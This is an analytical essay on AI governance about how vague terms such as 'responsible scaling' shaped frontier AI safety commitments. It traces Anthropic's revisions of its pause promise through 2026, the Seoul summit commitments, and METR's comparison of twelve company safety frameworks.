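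Soares rejected both assumptions. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," Soares wrote, while welcoming that companies were starting to write down when they would pause. Under existing policies, the most conscientious companies kept scaling and gave only vague conditions for stopping. Soares wanted developers to promise instead not to scale further unless they really needed to, and to say in advance what would show that they did.

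Another objection was to the definition of an RSP. "Oliver", presumably Habryka, wanted ARC Evals to write that an RSP specifies what a developer *claims* it is prepared to handle, and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* agrees. ARC Evals' wording implies that the developer's judgment is correct. If a developer overestimates its security and publishes a policy on that basis, then either the document isn't an RSP or the definition implies something false. With "claims" added, the document would still be an RSP, but one that is wrong about what the developer can handle.

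Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies in "RSPs are pauses done right", arguing that a policy of this kind sets concrete conditions for stopping. ARC Evals argued similarly on its page that, if the evaluations were accurate enough, development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where the worries proved overblown. This is a good defence of a policy that has such conditions. It is a weaker defence of the name, because a company can call its policy an RSP, or let others call it one, without setting any conditions.

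The term "conditional pause commitment" would have been harder to use loosely. Amazon and Meta could discuss their general sense of responsibility under the heading "responsible capability scaling", but the same text under "conditional pause commitments" would have looked like a refusal to answer. But a reader who saw only the words "pause commitment" might not expect ARC Evals' exception, which allowed a company to continue past the point of danger if its rivals were worse.

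The dispute also differs from the ones Gallie described in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, in which each side claims that its own use of a term is the correct one. Soares and the other critics mostly wanted people to stop using the phrase "responsible scaling". They weren't arguing that a different policy deserved the name.

ARC Evals kept the name when it revised its page on 26 October. It was responding to the worry about regulation and to a concern that it might seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one. It wrote that voluntary commitments won't be enough to contain the risks, and that it doesn't intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". It described RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". The British government published its own version for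 policymakers and companies the next day.

ARC Evals had always hoped that RSPs would help regulators indirectly, by giving companies practice with tests and protections that a law might later require. Anthropic was more direct. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about its RSP at the Bletchley summit, and the company wrote in its *Policy Recap Q4 2023* that it hoped the RSP could be "a prototype for potential regulatory approaches".

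Stilgoe's *Figuring on Biggering* also criticized the government's phrase during the week of the summit. It opened with the lines from Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax* in which a manufacturer says he meant no harm but had to keep making his business bigger. Stilgoe argued that proposals for responsible capability scaling couldn't be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI's risks. That objection is about who does the assessing, so a more exact definition of "scaling" wouldn't answer it.

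### Why others chose different names

In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI called its planned policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It said it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because its models could become much more capable without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI later changed the name to "Preparedness Framework" and kept this explanation almost word for word, so the explanation doesn't account for its choice of either name.

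The disagreement was only about the word. ARC Evals' footnote had already extended "scaling" to improvements that need no extra computing power, and the government's phrase explicitly included capability. But a reader who hadn't seen the footnote could easily think that an RSP was only about bigger models, so OpenAI had some reason to want a different name. It may also have wanted to avoid adopting a competitor's term, although it didn't say so.

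The finished framework had much in common with an RSP. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding protections. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't get the risk below critical. The British government had asked for this kind of stopping condition in September. ARC Evals had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months, and the Preparedness Framework arguably counted as one, though OpenAI didn't call it an RSP.

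Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and doesn't seem to have explained the choice of name. The framework acknowledges its sources in a footnote, which cites the British government's paper, ARC Evals' page, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. The announcement, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, says it follows "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the government's phrase rather than ARC Evals'. Later that year, staff at Google DeepMind (2024) likened their framework to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the key difference was that theirs applied to Google.

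By May 2024, "RSP" could mean either Anthropic's policy or any document of that type. When companies made safety commitments in Seoul that month, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* summarised them as a promise to "make responsible scaling policies", though several of the companies used other names. METR, which had coined the phrase, eventually adopted a neutral one. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the documents of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and calls them all "frontier AI safety policies".

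METR hasn't given an obvious reason for the change, but a practical one is that calling OpenAI's framework an RSP would be confusing when OpenAI had explained why it wasn't using that name and Anthropic had a policy with exactly that title. The neutral term also avoids describing the scaling as responsible. But it no longer suggests a condition or a pause, so it could apply to Meta's 2023 answer as easily as to Anthropic's. METR makes up for this by describing what the documents contain. In the first edition of its comparison, in August 2024, it noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds.

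## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Unlike most of the companies that answered the British government in 2023, Anthropic named a condition under which it would stop. It has since rewritten that promise several times. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of 1 April 2026 in which he accuses the company of breaking its promises.

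Some of those safety procedures didn't exist yet. Anthropic sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, which it later said was intentional. It had also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 protections. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because dangerous abilities don't naturally group into levels.

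The 2023 policy also had an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI policy research group GovAI, quotes the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence.

The exception in version 2, of October 2024, applied if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It required neither a bad actor nor an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act. ARC Evals had recommended a similar exception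 in 2023.

The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. A reader could easily miss the exception to this commitment, which was in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its central table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own column includes keeping its ASL-3 protections. The industry column includes making a "strong argument" that a model won't lead to catastrophe, and, for the most capable models, security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote that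 it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". (The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document.)

Anthropic still promised to delay development and release in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

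| Version | Effective | Promise about stopping | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause scaling, delay release, or both, if safety procedures fall behind | Might loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections | Might lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
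| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay as needed | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors are careful |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, plus a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Anthropic's own judgment |

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival both build highly capable models in the same month. Version 3.0 wouldn't commit Anthropic to a delay, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it could call the situation an extreme emergency. Version 2 would probably have let it continue but required it to announce the exception. Anthropic said this kind of situation hadn't arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

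Version 3.0 does attach consequences to continuing in such a case, mostly disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments".

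In April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Anthropic said this clarified what was already true. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. In version 3.4, from July 2026 and apparently the latest, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific promises don't cover, whereas in 2023 it wrote that it would "commit to pause".

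### Binding to some readers, conditional to others

When someone complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz quotes this reply along with an account from Oliver Habryka, who had objected to the name "responsible scaling". Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

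Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, interprets the same history differently. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. In Karnofsky's account, the company could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund agree that many people took the promise as binding and that the company failed to correct them.

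Hubinger and Karnofsky don't quite contradict each other, because when a company will pause is a different question from whether it can change the conditions first. After version 3.0, Hubinger said that the earlier comment had been about where the lines were and hadn't meant that they would never move. That reading is possible, but someone who asks when a company will pause generally wants to know whether it really will.

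Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, was more critical of the drafting. Thomas wrote that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend, and that the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Thomas also thought that much of the 2023 text, and what employees said about it, made the promises sound firmer than they were. The promise was underspecified in the sense used earlier, because it gave a condition for pausing but left unclear how hard it would be to remove that condition before it applied.

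### The arguments over dropping the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements for the most advanced models. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

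Biology illustrates the first reason. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A policy of pausing if a model is dangerous is hard to apply when the evidence doesn't settle for months whether it is.

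Anthropic could have kept the promise by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, which it had never properly defined. It said it rejected this option because easy requirements would undermine the spirit of the policy. That choice counts in the company's favour, since outsiders would have found a weak definition harder to notice than a deleted promise.

Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. The aims were to push companies to build protections quickly, to try out practices that laws might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy had some success with the first aim. The company's models became harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, partly because many departments knew the company had publicly promised this.

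Karnofsky also felt that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause unilaterally, possibly for years. That created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but the argument is still serious, because a promise that depends on a measurement gives the promiser a reason to measure badly. The pressure also means that people at Anthropic took the promise seriously enough to worry about triggering it. A missed Roadmap goal is easier to admit, partly because it has smaller consequences.

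Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive after studying the details. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new Risk Reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models used only inside the company, but noted that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework".

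They also identified a change in Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and reserve the right to lower it if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements are conditional, but the old one calls for stronger protections when Anthropic knows little about its rivals.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but thought that it had still broken them and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic employees calling the new policy's contents commitments and suggested they say "intending" instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".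 According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the changes in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility.

### Two years of progress in one

Both remaining promises to delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which in practice means that it could greatly speed up AI research. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had two thresholds for this. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

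On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The timing looks convenient, although Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of such a rewrite from January 2025. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to what crossing the lower threshold would have required.

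In version 3.0, Anthropic set its single remaining threshold at a model that could bring about "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year. The threshold includes dates and a number but doesn't define progress. Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take it to mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and said it meant capabilities.

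An example in version 3.4 helps show how large the difference is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year. If AI doubled only the rate at which methods improve, efficiency would grow 9-fold and the total increase would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 with the usual growth in computing power, methods would have to improve 27-fold, or three times as fast as usual. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

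Effective scale is only an illustration, however. The threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic doesn't name a test or index that would measure them.

The period was also unclear. "Two years of 2018–2024 progress" might mean two average years or the two fastest. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced the dates with a new test. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This test is clearer and probably more demanding than an average, though a generation of models has no fixed length.

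Attributing the doubling to automated research is perhaps the hardest part, because progress could also double if a company hired more people or bought more chips. Under version 3.4, it must be "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. That fairly low bar makes sense for a warning sign, but two careful people could easily disagree about whether a given case meets it.

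The July revision also specified that AI doesn't cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose that progress once ran at 10 units a year, would now run at 5 without AI, and still runs at 10 with it. AI has doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it excludes this case because it is trying to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. It added a second way to cross the threshold, which is for models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

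In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Amodei attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said this was starting to happen at Anthropic too. That resembles the threshold's "dramatic acceleration" caused by automated research, but the passage gives no rate and doesn't mention the threshold. Progress 1.5 times as fast as before might also seem drastic, but it wouldn't meet the threshold.

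The following month Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed among the company's faults that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei treated this as ordinary business. If the figure is right, Claude is well short of replacing every researcher, but the figure doesn't show how much faster progress has become. In November Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successors without any human involvement, but might be able to in the near future. That ability is more extreme than the threshold requires, so Anthropic's models could have reached the threshold even if he was right.

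### "Pause", "delay" and "pace"

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety work.

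People described this in different ways. The Associated Press story, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), used "delays", as Amodei had. A forum post the same day, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called it a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) applied "pause" to the release.

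"Delay" suits the training run, because Anthropic moved its planned start date in 2026, and "pause" suits the general release, because it will resume when the filters are good enough. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had used the words the other way around, promising to pause scaling and/or delay deployment.

Amodei avoided calling the overall approach a pause. The essay calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable, though it adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He prefers the word "pace", which the September essay said "does not mean halting model training". Others had used this term earlier, too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They were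 concerned that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. By November, Amodei was using the word for a plan whose first steps Anthropic was taking by itself.

"Six-week delay" can also mislead, because it describes one training run and not AI progress as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate also doesn't measure the value of the security work Anthropic said the time was for, and six weeks of that work could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

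Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a 37-day delay for superintelligence. These figures are forecasts, but even the largest is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

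Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The November announcement is another borderline case. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's headline, and the company kept selling its existing models.

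### Who paid for the unclear wording

People who made decisions based on the promise probably lost the most. Mowshowitz says many relied on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped grade the companies' policies in 2023, wrote that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss critics. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, but a smaller one than an earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities. The evidence is testimony from people on both sides, and nobody has counted how many people would have chosen differently.

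Ó hÉigeartaigh also alleged that Anthropic had used the promise to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. This would be a much greater harm, but the evidence for it is weaker. Thomas replied that the intention was to make such rules easier to put into law by showing that they worked, and asked how the wording had made regulation less likely.

The vagueness also hurt Anthropic, which lost some people's trust and had to work with a policy that its own staff understood in different ways. Karnofsky recalls that some people thought ASL-3 security meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had a lower standard in mind. Anthropic chose the lower standard in version 2.2 of the policy, the same month it activated the protections. With a clearer standard, the security team would have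 known earlier what to build.

Better drafting could have prevented those problems, and perhaps the argument over whether Anthropic broke a promise. Habryka and Karnofsky agree that the old policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, but disagree about what the company owed to people who had believed it.

But clearer wording wouldn't have settled whether a company should stop if its rivals won't, because people who understand the difference between slowing down and stopping still disagree about which is safe. Anthropic thinks that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in front. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to slowing from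 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

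## The argument that vague terms made agreement possible

People who disagree about whether a company should ever stop alone can still sign the same document, as long as its wording leaves the question open. This suggests a defence of vague terms. If the people writing safety commitments had insisted on exact definitions, they might have had fewer companies to commit. The argument has three premises:

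1. Parties that disagree about how dangerous AI is won't sign a precise text.
2. A shared phrase gives them something to work on together.
3. As they work, practice narrows what the phrase means.

ARC Evals pitched responsible scaling to people with opposite views of AI risk, hoping the idea would appeal to both groups, but it didn't want the phrase itself to be vague.

### Where the idea comes from

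Star and Griesemer (1989) wrote in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation." They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory about how changing environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of disappearing wildlife. Amateur collectors liked the expeditions and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. The museum did well even though these people never agreed on what it was for.

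They explained this partly through what they called boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". One was California, which the collectors mapped by campsites and trails and the biologists by shaded ecological zones. The maps had the same outline, so the two groups could work separately and still know they were talking about the same territory.

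The explanation depended on strict methods as well as flexibility. Grinnell required collectors to record the habitat and time of each capture in a notebook with a standard format. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. Nobody had to accept or even understand Grinnell's theory, but a specimen with a careless label was of little use to him. In 2010 Star complained that people who borrowed the idea of boundary objects had concentrated on the flexibility and neglected the rest.

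In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg went further. He argued that clarity isn't a sensible standard for judging how well an organisation works, because its members have conflicting goals that an ambiguous message may serve better. In a sentence quoted in The Uncertainty Project's *What is the right amount of 'Strategic Ambiguity'?* (2023), he wrote that people use ambiguity to "foster agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations". For example, a manager might announce that quality comes first, and both engineers and sales staff might support this because the engineers take it to mean fewer defects and the sales staff take it to mean quicker replies to customers. According to Cappellaro et al. (2023), a 2006 study by Giroux showed that the growing number of meanings of the term "quality management"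 helped the practice spread around the world, with little collective intention behind the ambiguity.

Eisenberg also saw that speakers can use ambiguity to disown any interpretation that becomes inconvenient. For instance, a company that has kept its intentions vague can leave a partnership without "losing face". His theory therefore predicts that vague commitments will attract signatures and be easy to get out of.

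The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a superficially similar point in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it. Two judges might agree that a landlord must return a deposit because the lease requires it, even if one thinks the law should protect the weak and the other thinks it should help markets work.

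But Eisenberg described nearly the opposite. Eisenberg's colleagues agree on an abstraction to avoid a dispute about details, while Sunstein's judges agree on the details and leave the abstraction unsettled. In AI, Sunstein's kind of agreement might be several companies promising to lock up their model weights, some because they fear terrorists and others because they fear competitors. That promise doesn't need any vague words. Sunstein's theory supports the hope that people with different views of the risk can cooperate, but it gives no reason to think they need a vague phrase to do so.

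### An invented negotiation

Suppose two companies are negotiating a safety text whose strictness can range from 0, which demands nothing, to 10, which demands an end to AI development. The cautious company will sign only a text it can read as 7 or higher, and the relaxed company only one it can read as 3 or lower.

| Strictness of the text | Cautious company signs? | Relaxed company signs? |
|---|---|---|
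| Exactly 3 | No | Yes |
| Exactly 5 | No | No |
| Exactly 7 | Yes | No |
| Open to readings from 4 to 6 | No | No |
| Open to readings from 2 to 8 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one company will sign only a text it can read as setting a strictness of at least 7, and another will sign only a text it can read as setting at most 3. No precise text gets both signatures, because no number meets both conditions, and a compromise at 5 gets neither. A vague text can get both if its range of readings is wide enough. Readings from 2 to 8 would satisfy both companies, but readings from 4 to 6 would still be too weak for the first and too strict for the second.

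The relaxed company may sign the text without changing what it does. If it acts on the strictest reading it accepts, 3, its conduct improves only if it would otherwise have acted below 3. A company that would have acted at 1, for example, improves by 2 points, or by only 1 point if it chooses the loosest reading, 2. The cautious company may have been acting at 7 already, and the text would let it drop to 2 and still claim to comply.

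The example also shows why practice can't easily narrow the meaning. Suppose that after a few years everyone understands the text as requiring between 5 and 8. The relaxed company would never have signed the text with that meaning, so it will stay only if it has changed its mind about the risk or if leaving has become too embarrassing or damaging. If the accepted meaning narrows to between 2 and 4 instead, the cautious company has its name on a text it considers inadequate.

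### What the companies signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best real case to compare with this. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. They included the six companies whose policies reviewers had graded in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was updated in February 2025 to add organisations, and METR counts four additional companies in all.

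The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, a promise that the UK government featured in its press release. They also promised to assign responsibility for these commitments within the company, to be open about how they were carrying them out, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

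The companies kept most of the important choices. Each could set its own thresholds, based on what a model can do, estimates of risk, safeguards, how people will use the model, or some other factor. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying the promises to assess a model before and during training, consider the results of evaluations, and ask governments about the thresholds. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

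The definition of "frontier AI" left another gap. The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, they did not cover any model from a signatory whose best model was well behind its rivals'. That may have made signing easier for smaller developers.

Other parts were firmer. Each company promised to explain how it had chosen its thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. People were supposed to be able to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. The deadline was reasonably exact.

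The companies' signatures on a loose text don't show which stricter texts they would have refused. Their positions had been far apart, though. In 2023 Anthropic had published conditions for pausing, while Meta's answer to the British government on responsible scaling hadn't mentioned pausing. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* welcomed the addition of Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company. These three would probably have found it harder to accept a text built around one American company's thresholds.

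Some evidence also suggests that companies will sign something more specific. At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to open up their systems for testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Precision didn't stop these companies from signing. It didn't guarantee that they would act on time either, but it made the delay easier to see than if they had promised access "as appropriate".

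The wording in Seoul may also have been loose because nobody knew what the right thresholds were. The signatories wrote that their approaches might change "given the evolving state of the science". Governments had no thresholds to offer either. On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the European Union set a goal of developing shared thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the invented negotiation, a company that couldn't tell whether it wanted a 3 or a 7 would also prefer a text that left the number open, even if it agreed with everyone else about the danger.

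The second premise, that a shared phrase gives people something to work on, fits the Seoul commitments only loosely, because the words "responsible scaling" don't appear in them. Instead, the companies shared an assignment to write, by a certain date, a "safety framework" that covered certain points. That may have been more useful than a phrase, since each company knew what to produce. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025, and it noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

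The companies agreed on an outline and each filled in the details, much as the museum's collaborators shared the outline of a map but drew the inside themselves. With Grinnell's labels, a biologist could compare two specimens because both collectors had recorded the same facts in the same way. The Seoul signatories had no equivalent, since they never agreed to use the same tests or report the same kinds of results.

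### Twelve frameworks with similar headings

METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, first in March 2025 and again in December.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Protections for deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
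| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| When and how often to evaluate | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

If every framework had every element, each column would total 108. The totals are 84 in March and 89 in December, so the frameworks share a lot of structure and came to share slightly more. Some of the change may come from METR reading the same passages differently, but several companies had also revised their documents.

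The most common elements are largely ones that a company could want regardless of its views on catastrophic risk. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, which are also valuable trade secrets. Only eight include conditions for halting development, a step that would be expensive and hard to justify without a belief in severe risks. This is roughly what Sunstein's theory would predict, because companies can agree on a particular protection for different reasons.

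A framework can count towards these totals without making a firm commitment. xAI is among the nine with capability thresholds, and the passage METR quotes from its framework refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". xAI's earlier draft described procedures that "could be used", and the final version still doesn't commit the company to using them.

Every framework except Cohere's covers biological weapons or something close to them, so this danger is a good test of how much substance the frameworks share. Suppose a new model helps a biology student make a known toxin. The model is much more useful for this than the tools available in 2021, but not much more useful than what was online in 2023.

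This model would probably reach OpenAI's "high" threshold, which covers giving novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. It might not reach Anthropic's lower weapons threshold as METR quoted it in March, because Anthropic compared models with online resources from 2023. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether a non-expert could make "a viable pandemic agent", which a toxin is not, because it doesn't spread from person to person. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on whether the model's help added to the expected harm "at severe scale". Two companies could therefore get the same test results for this model and correctly reach different conclusions about whether it needs stronger protections.

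Meta and Amazon might also do different things after a model reached a threshold. Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. METR found a condition for halting deployment in Amazon's framework but none for halting development, so Amazon could presumably keep developing a model that it couldn't yet release.

The frameworks do share some substance, however. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft all distinguish, in one form or another, between helping less skilled people get known weapons and helping experts develop new ones. The Seoul commitments did not require this or even mention biology. The distinction is sensible and gives outsiders a better idea of what "severe risk" means than the commitments did.

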